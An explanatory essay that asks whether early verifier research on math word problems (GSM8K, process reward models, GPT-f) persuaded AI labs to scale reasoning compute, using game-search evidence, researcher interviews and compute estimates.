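# Did early verifier research persuade AI labs to scale reasoning compute?

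## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Until 2024, AI companies improved these models mostly by making them bigger and training them on more text. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a *reasoning model*, and most other developers soon released their own. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A lab's *reasoning compute* is the computation it spends on that reinforcement learning and on longer thinking each time somebody asks a question.

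Researchers had for some years used a cruder method to get better answers from language models. They had a model write many solutions to the same problem, then picked one with a *verifier*, a model trained to score whether a solution, or a step of one, is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that adding a verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

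The claim is that early verifier studies sped up AI, though some of the researchers who ran them had safety in mind. According to this claim, the results showed AI labs that using more compute for reasoning was worthwhile, so the labs invested in it and progress came sooner than it otherwise would have. This could be true even if no model the labs released contains one of these verifiers.

### One word problem, six solutions

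A simple problem from Cobbe and colleagues' study illustrates the remaining definitions. A kennel keeps 3 German Shepherds and 2 bulldogs. Each shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and each bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? Suppose a model writes six solutions, three of them identical.

| Working | Final answer | Label by final answer | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
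| 3 × 5 = 15; 2 × 3 = 6; 15 + 6 = 21; 21 × 7 = 147 | 147 | correct | none |
| 3 × 7 = 21; 21 × 7 = 147 | 147 | correct | step 1 |
| 5 × 7 = 35; 3 × 7 = 21; 35 + 21 = 56 (three times) | 56 | incorrect | step 3 |
| 5 × 7 = 35; 2 × 7 = 14; 35 + 14 = 49 | 49 | incorrect | step 2 |

The wrong answers 56 and 49 came from real versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. One with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave 56 because it counted one dog of each breed, and one with 6 billion gave 49. The solution that multiplies 3 by 7 and then by 7 again was invented for this example. Its steps make no sense, but they give 147.

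*Majority voting* means sampling many solutions and returning the most common final answer, without using a verifier. Here it returns 56, which is wrong. Voting works well when correct solutions reach the same answer and incorrect ones reach different answers, but it works badly when most of the samples make the same mistake.

*Best-of-N* means sampling N solutions and returning the one the verifier scores highest. With N = 6, it can return the correct answer, 147, even though most of the samples are wrong, if the verifier is good enough. The verifier's quality depends largely on its training labels.

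An *outcome reward model* is a verifier trained only on whether the final answer was right, as shown in the third column of the table. These labels are easy to produce because a computer can compare each answer with the answer key. They are sometimes misleading because the nonsensical solution gets the same label as the sound one. Cobbe and colleagues used verifiers of this type and noted that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning.

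A *process reward model* is a verifier trained on labels for each step of a solution. Somebody has to read the working and find the first wrong step, so Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) needed human labelers to build PRM800K, the step-level dataset they released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their model gives each step a probability of being correct, and multiplying these probabilities gives the score for the whole solution. If each of the four steps in the sound solution gets 0.95, the solution scores 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If the nonsensical one gets 0.10 for its first step and 0.90 for the next, it scores 0.09 and is not selected.

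Unlike all of these methods, reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes the generator, the model that writes the solutions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model's parameters so that the correct answers become more likely, and repeat with the same questions. For the kennel problem, a few lines of code can assign a reward of 1 if the final answer equals 147 and 0 if it does not. The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where "verifiable" refers to the checking rule and not to a trained verifier. Lambert writes that most set-ups for mathematics and code use no learned reward model, though a developer can add one. So a lab could adopt reinforcement learning on a large scale without ever training a verifier.

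### Paying in training and paying at test time

*Test-time compute* is computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A lab pays for training once per model, however many people use it afterwards, but pays for test-time compute with every question. Best-of-100 needs a hundred solutions per question and a verifier to score them all. A small model used this way can cost more per answer than a large model that writes a single solution, even though the small one was far cheaper to train.

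Reasoning models use more compute in both training and inference. Reinforcement learning adds to the training compute, and Lambert points out that models trained with a lot of it often write longer responses, which take more compute to generate, and that the extra length is associated with better performance.

Most of the verifier work demonstrated a different method from the one the labs later scaled. Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues showed that searching over finished solutions from a fixed generator improves the result. Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning on the generator a natural next step but deliberately left it out. OpenAI (2024), in the system card for o1, describes models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought. Moving from the first method to the second meant inferring that if picking among a hundred short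 attempts improves results, training a model to make one long attempt should too. That inference is sensible, but neither OpenAI study showed this. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came closer in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained the generator as well, with rewards from final-answer checks in some runs and from verifiers in others.

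### Four ways a study can influence a lab

*Influence by result* happens when a study changes what a lab believes and funds, whether or not the lab uses its method. For example, a research director might read that adding a verifier improves performance as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, conclude that reasoning compute is undervalued, and fund a reinforcement learning project that has no verifier. *Influence by technique* happens when a lab builds a study's method into its models or training. A study can also influence a lab through a dataset or benchmark it produces, and through the people who learned the subject by working on it.

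The claim is that the results of early verifier research influenced how much AI labs spent on reasoning compute. Those labs may never have used the method, so the research could have had this effect only by changing what they believed. A change in belief is harder to trace than other kinds of influence, which leave plenty of citations, code, test scores and lists of authors, so it is easy to count those instead.

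Citations to a dataset are the easiest to misread as evidence of influence. Cobbe and colleagues published their 8,500 math word problems as GSM8K, and Uesato and colleagues ran all their experiments on it a year later. *TinyGSM* (2023), a study of very small models, describes GSM8K as the gold-standard benchmark for its purpose and also trains a verifier, so both the dataset and the technique influenced it. Every paper that uses GSM8K cites Cobbe and colleagues, but that citation alone is no evidence that anybody changed their mind about where to use computation, because the group could have released the same problems without inventing a verifier.

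The influence of the verifier results is hard to separate from that of the researchers, because many of them later worked on o1. OpenAI's list of o1 contributors names seven of the 2021 verifier study's twelve authors, including Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 work overall. It also names five of the ten people who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Two people belong to both groups, which makes ten individuals, and the list also includes two of the DeepMind authors, Francis Song and Jonathan Uesato. This overlap shows that experience passed from one project to the next, but not which way the influence ran. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they were searching for "methods with more favorable scaling laws" than simply enlarging the model. The list would be the same whether the verifier result convinced these researchers that reasoning compute was worth scaling, or they already suspected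 it was and this led them first to verifiers and later to o1.

The studies could have influenced a lab even if its model shows no sign of the technique. OpenAI's one-line description of o1 doesn't mention a verifier, but the training may still have used one, and the omission isn't evidence about what persuaded the company to start scaling reasoning compute.

### The links in the chain

The claim holds only if four things are true: the people who set a lab's budget knew of the verifier results, the results changed what they believed, that change in belief changed the budget, and nothing else would have changed the budget at about the same time. Moderate confidence in each condition therefore leaves fairly low confidence in the claim. Someone who gives each condition a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the claim about a 24 percent chance.

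Of the steps the claim depends on, the labs' knowledge of the research is the least doubtful. Several of the people who ran the o1 project had co-written the 2021 study, and outsiders could read the papers too. In late 2023, newspapers reported rumors of a secret OpenAI project called Q*. For Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project*, a journalist with no inside sources read OpenAI's two verifier papers and guessed that the company was combining language models with search, and ideally with reinforcement learning. Rival labs could have drawn the same conclusion from them.

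It is more doubtful that the research changed beliefs, because a result can do little to persuade people who are already convinced. Suppose a research director thinks there is a 30 percent chance that scaling reasoning compute will work, then sees a result that is four times as likely if it works as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, her estimate rises to 63 percent, which could well lead her to fund the work. A director who started at 90 percent rises to 97 and probably does what he already planned to do. Some testimony suggests that OpenAI's leadership resembled the second director. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast episode recorded after o1's release, Brown said that much of the leadership was convinced something in this direction had to work and kept investing through early setbacks. He did not say where that conviction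 came from, and earlier verifier results are one possible source. Lightman, the first author of the 2023 verifier study, said he was less convinced at the outset. He changed his mind when a model trained with the o1 method beat all the team's earlier "bespoke systems" on mathematics tests. If those systems included his own step-level verifier, as seems likely, then the verifier had not been enough to convince him.

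A lab may believe that reasoning compute is worthwhile and still not spend more on it, because it prefers to use its chips to train a larger model or is waiting until the engineering is stable. It may also increase its spending on reasoning compute for a reason that has little to do with research findings, such as a competitor's launch.

The last link concerns *counterfactual influence*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the study. This is hard to establish because of *overdetermination*, in which several causes are present and each would have been enough to produce the outcome. Game-playing programs had shown years earlier that longer search improves play. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that language models do better when prompted to reason step by step. For every lab except OpenAI, o1 itself was a conspicuous demonstration that more reasoning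 compute helps. The verifier studies could still have had a partial influence if, without them, the labs would have reached the same budgets later, perhaps by six months. One can only estimate such a delay, for instance by comparing labs that saw the evidence at different times.

The four-link chain may oversimplify how labs were persuaded. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that tracing an outcome to a single root cause leaves out feedback loops and diffuse contributions, and that with complex systems it is usually more fruitful to ask how various factors contributed. Verifier results may have persuaded labs partly by making other evidence more believable, so that a director who had seen both took the step-by-step prompting results more seriously. The four links can help find where the claim is weak, but they can't show exactly how much credit each factor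 deserves.

### Why it matters for safety research

Hendrycks and Mazeika call it a *capabilities externality* when work toward a safety goal also makes AI systems more capable in general. They advise safety researchers to measure both how much a method advances the safety goal and how it affects general performance, such as accuracy on standard tests. The two effects are often hard to separate. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared benchmark scores across dozens of models and found that many supposed measures of safety rise and fall with general capability.

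This advice is hard to apply to verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues gave better scaling as their motive and did not mention alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Uesato and colleagues did consider safety, since reasoning that people can follow may help them catch deceptive or unethical behavior. Lightman and colleagues argued that checking each step is safer than rewarding outcomes, and found that it also scored higher. They called this a "negative alignment tax" and hoped it would encourage other developers to adopt the method. But the higher score that might persuade developers to adopt a safety method is also a capabilities externality by Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition.

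Their proposed test would detect that higher score, because it measures how the method affects performance, but it would miss influence by result. If the claim is right, the larger side effect came from how people with budgets interpreted the score, and it could have been large even if every lab had discarded the verifier. A safety researcher deciding whether to publish would then have to consider who will read the result and what they might buy because of it. If the claim is wrong because the labs were already convinced, or were about to be convinced by something else, withholding the papers would have deprived safety research of their findings while delaying the scaling of reasoning compute little or not at all.

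## What researchers already believed about thinking time, 2016 to 2021

Before October 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues described their verifier, the best evidence that test-time compute was worth using came from game-playing programs. OpenAI's researchers knew of this evidence, and some had started looking for a similar effect in language models, so the verifier result may not have been what persuaded them.

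### Search at play time in Go and poker

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. AlphaGo and its successors combine neural networks with search. In AlphaZero, a later version that also plays chess, a single network takes the board position and outputs a list of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. The program could play the top move on that list immediately, but it first runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries possible continuations and goes deepest into the ones the network rates highly.

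Noam Brown, who later worked on o1, spent his PhD building poker programs. In the slides for his thesis, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, he describes how a chess program searches. It looks about ten moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a value network, and then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best move. Suppose a capture initially seems to have a 70 percent chance of winning, the highest of any move. A few moves further on, the program finds a reply that cuts the chance to 20 percent. It instead plays a quieter move that keeps the chance at 55 percent against every reply. The value network works much like a verifier, since it scores unfinished lines of play so that the program can choose among them.

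The search made AlphaGo much stronger. Brown said in Sequoia Capital's interview with the o1 team that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than top humans when it had to move instantly. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without human games, had a measured rating of 5185. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts that rating more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Under the usual rating formula, a player 1,500 points behind should win about one game in 5,600.

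Poker needed a different kind of search because the players' cards are hidden, and the value of a position depends on what each player believes the other holds. In 2015 Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University played its program Claudico against four professionals over 80,000 hands. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per 100 hands, according to the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026). Two years later the group's next program, Libratus, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands. *Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a rough strategy for the whole game, computed in advance, and a search that repeatedly works out a more detailed strategy as each hand unfolds. The program also had a module that patched its strategy in response to its opponents' play, so it is unclear from the two matches how much of the improvement came from search.

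In Latent.Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast episode from June 2025, Brown said that letting programs think before acting in poker, Hanabi (a cooperative card game) and Diplomacy (a board game of negotiation) was equivalent to making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. This was a spoken estimate, and the hosts' notes for the episode give 1,000 to 10,000. The upper end is presumably an extrapolation, since checking it would take an enormous model. Even the lower end is far above the 30-fold increase in model size that Cobbe and colleagues reported as equivalent to using a verifier on word problems. Anyone who took the game results at face value would have found the verifier's gain modest.

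The game results left open whether anything similar could work for language. A Go program can search because the rules specify which moves are legal and who has won, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no comparable rules. Brown still saw this as the obstacle in February 2023, when he worked at Meta. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he said that language models had a fixed inference cost, that the methods used in poker and Go were "always relatively domain specific", and that a truly general way to spend more computation could bring "huge, huge gains", though how to do it was a big open question. He said this sixteen months after the verifier paper came out and more than a year before o1, so he wasn't speaking with hindsight about o1. His remarks show that he, a future o1 researcher, based his confidence in thinking time on games and did not think the problem of applying it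 to language was solved.

### Jones's exchange rate

Most of the evidence from games came from comparing a program that searches with one that doesn't. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training a given amount of search can replace. It appeared in April 2021, six months before the verifier study.

Jones, an independent researcher in London, used Hex, a game with simple rules and a board that can be any size. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. He rated the snapshots by having them play one another, and also tested the best against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

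Jones mainly aimed to predict performance on large boards from results on small ones, and compared training with search as an extra. During training, every network searched 64 positions, or nodes, per move. Jones then took finished snapshots for the 9×9 board and let them search anywhere from 1 to 512 nodes. The training search stayed at 64 throughout, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out in a reanalysis, so any difference in a snapshot's strength came from search at test time.

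Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in test-time compute at the same playing strength. The relationship is a power law, in which multiplying training compute by *k* divides the test-time compute needed by about *k*^1.18. Doubling training compute therefore cuts the test-time compute needed by a little more than half.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports that one of Jones's smaller networks uses about 4.12 million arithmetic operations per node. Suppose one player is trained with a quadrillion (10^15) operations and searches 300 nodes per move. A second player has a network of the same size but receives ten times as much training. By Jones's rate, the second player needs to search only 20 nodes per move to play equally well.

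| | Lightly trained player | Heavily trained player |
|---|---|---|
| Training, in quadrillions of operations | 1 | 10 |
| Nodes searched per move | 300 | 20 |
| Operations per move | 1.24 billion | 82 million |
| Total after 1 million moves, in quadrillions | 2.2 | 10.1 |
| Total after 100 million moves, in quadrillions | 125 | 18 |

The lightly trained player needs less total compute until each player has made about 7.8 million moves, after which the heavily trained one needs less. A company whose chatbot answers billions of easy questions is like someone planning 100 million moves, so it should put its compute into training, while someone who wants a single very hard answer should use more compute for search.

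Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one kind of compute could so easily replace the other. He explained that search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

The exchange rate between training and search has limits. A player can't search fewer than one node, so beyond a certain point more training can't reduce the search needed. For any one snapshot of a network, the gains from search follow an S-shaped curve and eventually flatten, so a weak network can't reach perfect play just by searching more. The rate also comes from one game, and nothing in the paper concerns language. Neumann and Gros's *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but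 this is little evidence of how well search can substitute for training.

Still, Jones's study is written evidence from before the verifier paper, and it came from people close to OpenAI. Jones credits the idea for the extra experiment to Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 study of how language models improve with size and then co-founded the rival company Anthropic. In the acknowledgements, Jones also thanks Jan Leike, Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton, all current or recent OpenAI staff at the time. Hilton later co-wrote the verifier paper with eleven others, so he, at least, had probably seen a measurement of how much test-time compute can substitute for training compute before the group reported its own. Brown also cited Jones's study in a 2023 thread about making such methods general.

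### A theorem prover with a learned guide

OpenAI tried guided search with a language model in 2020. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, which writes proofs in Metamath, a formal language in which a short program can check every step. Ilya Sutskever was then OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper's introduction compares proving theorems to playing Go because both offer an automatic test of success and a way to generate new training data. It cites AlphaZero's success as a reason to expect progress.

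GPT-f works backwards from the statement to be proved. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, for example, it can use the rule that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, with 4 + 1 as the third thing. That leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is true by the definition of 5. The language model generates the 4 + 1, which no mechanical rule would supply. It proposes 32 possible steps for each open goal, the checker rejects the invalid ones, and the rest add new goals to a tree. Each proof attempt expands 128 goals.

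The program has to decide which goal to work on next. At first it chose the goals reached by the steps that the language model had rated most probable. Polu and Sutskever then trained a value function to predict whether GPT-f would prove a given goal. They needed no human labelers, because earlier searches had shown which goals it had proved. When a step leaves several goals, all of them must be proved, so the system multiplies their predicted probabilities, much as Lightman and colleagues later did with the steps of a solution. If GPT-f had proposed 4 + 2 instead of 4 + 1, it would face the false goal 3 + 2 = 4 + 2, and a well-trained value function would give that goal a score near zero.

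The version with 700 million parameters proved 42.56 percent of about a thousand theorems before this training and 47.21 percent after two rounds. When Polu and Sutskever added the newly found proofs to the training data but left out the value function, the model reached only 43.15 percent, so most of the gain came from the value function's guidance. Making the model larger did not help at that point. A version with 1.5 billion parameters proved 42.39 percent without the value function, slightly less than the smaller version.

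With a deeper search, increasing the number of attempts per theorem from 2 to 32 also raised the success rate from 42.90 to 56.50 percent. The first doubling added 4.4 points and the last doubling added about 2.5. On a separate test set, the final system proved 56.22 percent of the theorems, compared with 21.16 percent for the best earlier system.

Thirteen months before the verifier paper, Polu and OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever, published a study in which a learned score and extra sampling both improved a language model's results on mathematics, while doubling the model's size did not. They thank Szymon Sidor and Jakub Pachocki, who later helped lead the o1 project, for inspiring many of the ideas. John Schulman, who later co-wrote the verifier paper, read drafts of the study.

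GPT-f could also count as verifier research, because its value function predicts whether a goal is provable, which is close to predicting whether a step is correct. If it does, verifier work began in 2020, and evidence that GPT-f influenced OpenAI would support the claim that such work mattered, but not the claim that the 2021 paper did. Unlike the 2021 paper's verifier, however, GPT-f's value function only saves time, because Metamath's checker is never wrong about a finished proof. Ordinary word problems have no such checker, so a system that picks among several written solutions has to trust the learned score, and GPT-f could not show whether that would work.

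### What OpenAI's researchers remember

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, dates OpenAI's interest in thinking time to 2020. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he recalls that the roadmap was "fairly obvious internally" just after the company had trained GPT-3. Alongside larger models and models that handle images, OpenAI was "beginning to make experiments with test time compute". He says that in 2021, after the founders of Anthropic had left, "we really started developing the idea of reasoning".

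McGrew was in a position to know, and GPT-f fits his dates. But he was speaking after reasoning models had succeeded, in an interview where he argued that all the basic ideas behind advanced AI were already visible in 2020. That argument gave him a reason to remember the roadmap as clear. Brown, speaking about the same company in the same year, warned that "a lot of this seems obvious in retrospect" but was not obvious at the time. McGrew also mentions test-time compute as one item on a list, and his account is compatible with the lab starting experiments on an idea it thought had a one-in-three chance of working.

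Brown told Latent.Space about a meal he had with Sutskever in late 2021, when Brown was at Meta. Sutskever asked when he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in every area. Brown said it was far off because language models would first need a general way to reason, which would take a long time to find. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought that "maybe it's not that hard". Brown later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had been working on the problem with reinforcement learning, and he believes they had had some success.

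This story is more credible than most because Brown admits in it that he got the timing wrong. But it doesn't show whether Sutskever's optimism came before the verifier results. Cobbe and colleagues published in October 2021 and must have had their results earlier, so Sutskever almost certainly knew about them by late 2021. His optimism could have come from GPT-f, unpublished experiments or the verifier.

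The unpublished work may have been part of GPT-Zero, a secret OpenAI project started by Sutskever that The Information reported on in November 2023. According to the video "Q* - Clues to the Puzzle?", which relays the report, the team expected language models to make new academic breakthroughs if they had more time and computing power to produce answers, and it experimented with test-time computation. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the verifier paper, reportedly had a key role. The hosts of the Latent.Space podcast date the project to 2021 but describe the story as unconfirmed. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had a larger program on test-time compute than the verifier paper alone, which may have been one of the project's published results or a related effort that shared a researcher.

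Giambattista Parascandolo, who leads a research team at OpenAI, gave a talk in October 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), in which he showed slides from 2021, when he joined the company to work on reasoning. Because they date from that time, the slides are better evidence than a later recollection. They describe what happened when he asked GPT-3 to think before answering. One problem concerned a shop that sold 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. Asked to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, then added them to get the correct total of 322.

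Another question was how many of a clarinet, a piano and a dog are musical instruments. GPT-3 often answered one. When he asked it to think, it still answered one, because it wrote that a piano is not an instrument. It reached two only when he asked it to break the question down step by step, and not every time. In a third test, GPT-3 had to count a list of 14 objects. It answered 20 and gave the correct number a probability of only 2 percent, but it counted correctly when it went through the list item by item.

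Parascandolo also showed an early plot of accuracy on math problems against the number of times he asked the model. It had one curve for plain questions and a much higher one for questions that included an instruction such as "think step by step". Both curves show the effect of test-time compute without a verifier. He was using step-by-step prompting inside OpenAI at about the time Google's researchers were preparing their January 2022 paper on it. According to the talk, he wanted a general-purpose reasoner that would not need separate training for every field. He also said that these prompted chains of thought were not robust and could not go on for long.

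The slides are stronger evidence than the interviews because he wrote them before anyone knew how the work would turn out, though he chose which ones to present afterwards. But he may have made them after the verifier results were already circulating inside the company, since he said he had joined three years earlier, which points to the autumn of 2021. The slides do show that OpenAI was hiring people to work on reasoning by then, and that at least one of them was pursuing longer thinking with a method that didn't involve checking answers.

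### A product of OpenAI's interest, or a cause of it

Of the evidence here, only GPT-f and Jones's study were certainly written before the verifier paper, and both support McGrew's account. OpenAI was therefore probably interested in test-time compute before October 2021, and the verifier paper probably came partly out of that interest. Parascandolo and other colleagues would still have been plotting accuracy against the number of samples even if Cobbe's team had never thought of a verifier.

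However, Brown told Latent.Space that many OpenAI researchers were interested in reasoning and reinforcement learning because they expected to run short of training data before they ran short of chips, and wanted methods that would learn more from each example. Someone with that motive could have worked on reasoning for years without proposing devoting a lot of computation to thinking time, and a graph showing accuracy rising with the number of sampled solutions would have been news to them.

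OpenAI's existing interest in thinking time could have led to the verifier experiment, and the result could still have determined how much the company spent next. But the 2021 paper deserves much credit only if OpenAI learned something from it that it had not already learned from GPT-f, the game programs and a few prompts to GPT-3. The obvious candidate is that a learned score could be trusted to pick correct answers written in ordinary language, where no program can check the reasoning.

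## The 2021 grade-school math verifiers

In 2021, language models rarely corrected mistakes they made early in a solution, so the rest of the solution was usually wrong too. Cobbe and colleagues hoped a verifier would overcome this problem, and OpenAI commissioned a set of word problems to test the idea.

### The GSM8K problems

GSM8K has roughly 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. Freelancers wrote the first thousand, and the data-labeling company Surge AI helped produce the rest. The writers could start from ideas generated by GPT-3, but they had to vary the settings and wording, because a model can do well on near-copies by memorizing one pattern. They also explained each solution in ordinary sentences, whereas some earlier datasets gave only equations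 or final answers.

Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or discarded those with conflicting answers. After another check of a sample, the team estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems had serious flaws. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, put the share at about 5 percent. One of their examples is a problem that mentions ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty at the end. Errors at this rate hardly affect comparisons between models that score below 60 percent, as OpenAI's did in 2021. They matter more for models that score roughly 95 percent, as the leading ones did by early 2025. By then, some developers had already stopped reporting GSM8K scores.

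### Training the verifier

The group compared verifiers with a baseline of *finetuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. They finetuned GPT-3 on the training problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and had it write one solution to each test problem. They focused on the versions with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. All the models could use a calculator, which removed many arithmetic errors.

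The verifier system took three steps to train:

1. Finetune a generator on the training problems for 2 epochs.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. Train a verifier for 1 epoch on the labeled solutions, about 750,000 in all.

On the test problems the system then used best-of-N with N = 100.

The generator trained for only 2 epochs because more training made its solutions too similar. As training went on, the 6-billion-parameter model's single answers kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was right soon fell, so the verifier would more often have had no correct solution to pick.

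The verifier started as a copy of the generator, with two extra parameters that turn one of the model's outputs into a score. Training it further to write solutions, as well as to score them, made its scores more accurate.

The idea of generating candidates and ranking them predated OpenAI's paper. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), which still recommends verifiers of this kind as an option that needs little compute, traces best-of-N to work by Charniak and Johnson in 2005. A month before OpenAI's paper, *Generate & Rank* (2021) described a smaller language model that both wrote solutions to math word problems, as bare equations, and ranked them. OpenAI's group generated solutions in ordinary language and ranked them with a separate verifier. They could also compare the gain from ranking with the gain from a much larger model, which hardly anybody else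 could do in 2021.

### What the verifier added

The 6-billion-parameter model, paired with a verifier of the same size, did slightly better than the finetuned 175-billion-parameter model. The 30-fold figure comes from the ratio of the two models' sizes, which is about 29.

The largest system, with 175 billion parameters in both the generator and the verifier, solved 55 percent of the test problems. In its announcement, OpenAI said this was nearly twice the accuracy of a finetuned GPT-3 and that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60 percent. OpenAI trained this verifier only once, whereas the other results in the comparison are averages of three runs.

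In one published example, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The finetuned 175-billion-parameter model set up the right equation, 5x = 100, but solved it as x = 25 and gave Jeff all 100 dollars. The large verifier picked a solution with the correct answer for Jeff's share, 80 dollars, while the small verifier picked one that gives him 400 dollars.

That choice fits the group's suspicion that verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of following the reasoning closely. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so greater size helped mostly by producing better candidate solutions.

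Verifiers did not help when the training set was small. The researchers think that a verifier trained on few problems memorizes the answers before it learns what good reasoning looks like. The larger verifiers needed fewer training problems to outperform finetuning.

Memorization also explains a difference between two ways of scoring. A *solution-level* verifier gives one score at the end, while a *token-level* verifier gives a score after every token, although its training label depends only on the final answer. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first, but it was still improving when the solution-level one had begun to memorize. With *dropout*, which randomly switches off part of the network during training to discourage memorization, the solution-level verifier reached about the same accuracy as the token-level one. On these problems, then, scoring every token helped mainly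 by reducing memorization.

The result most relevant to test-time compute is less encouraging. With the 6-billion-parameter system, accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to 400, then fell. The group attributes the fall to longer searches being more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. If, for example, one in every thousand solutions to a problem is wrong but gets a near-perfect score, the chance of drawing at least one of them is about 10 percent with 100 solutions and 96 percent with 3,200.

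Taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions reduced the problem. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. But the group used 100 solutions and no vote in most of its experiments, because that gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of compute.

### What the 30-fold gain cost

The comparison with a larger model leaves out the computation needed to write and score 100 solutions. Two papers that OpenAI had already published make it possible to estimate this. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a model needs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, and about 6 per parameter for each token of training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that every size of the model was trained on 300 billion tokens. The estimates below assume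 that a solution has 200 tokens and that scoring it takes as much computation as writing it.

| Arithmetic operations | 6 billion parameters, 100 solutions and a verifier | 175 billion parameters, one solution |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 1.08 × 10²² | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Writing solutions, per problem | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Scoring solutions, per problem | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | none |
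| Total per problem | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 × 10¹⁴ |

The small system needs about a 29th of the larger system's training compute but 7 times as much test-time compute. It uses 3.04 × 10²³ fewer operations in training and 4.1 × 10¹⁴ more on each problem, so its total compute exceeds the larger system's after about 740 million problems. A company that answers 10 million questions a day would reach that point in 74 days.

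For other settings, let *L* and *S* be the numbers of parameters in the large and small models, *k* the number of solutions, *D* the number of training tokens and *T* the length of a solution. The saving lasts for 3*D*(*L* − *S*) / [*T*(2*kS* − *L*)] problems. Halving the solution length would double the figure to about 1.5 billion. With 14 solutions or fewer, the small system also uses less compute per problem, so the saving never runs out, though the system would presumably lose some accuracy.

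These figures ignore the compute used to read the question and to train the verifier, which is tiny by comparison. They also count all operations equally, although chips usually score a finished text more efficiently than they write a new one. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model was probably the one that the GPT-3 paper lists at 6.7 billion. In that case the training ratio is 26 and the saving lasts for about 650 million problems. OpenAI had already trained both models, so the calculation mattered only for models it had yet to train.

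In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed the same result as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. They estimated a gain of more than 26 for the verifier, since the small system slightly outscored a model with 26 times its training compute. They also estimated that running it took 200 times as much compute as generating one answer from the small model. Prompting a model to reason step by step had a smaller gain, more than 9 on some tests, but took much less extra compute, up to 10 times the usual amount.

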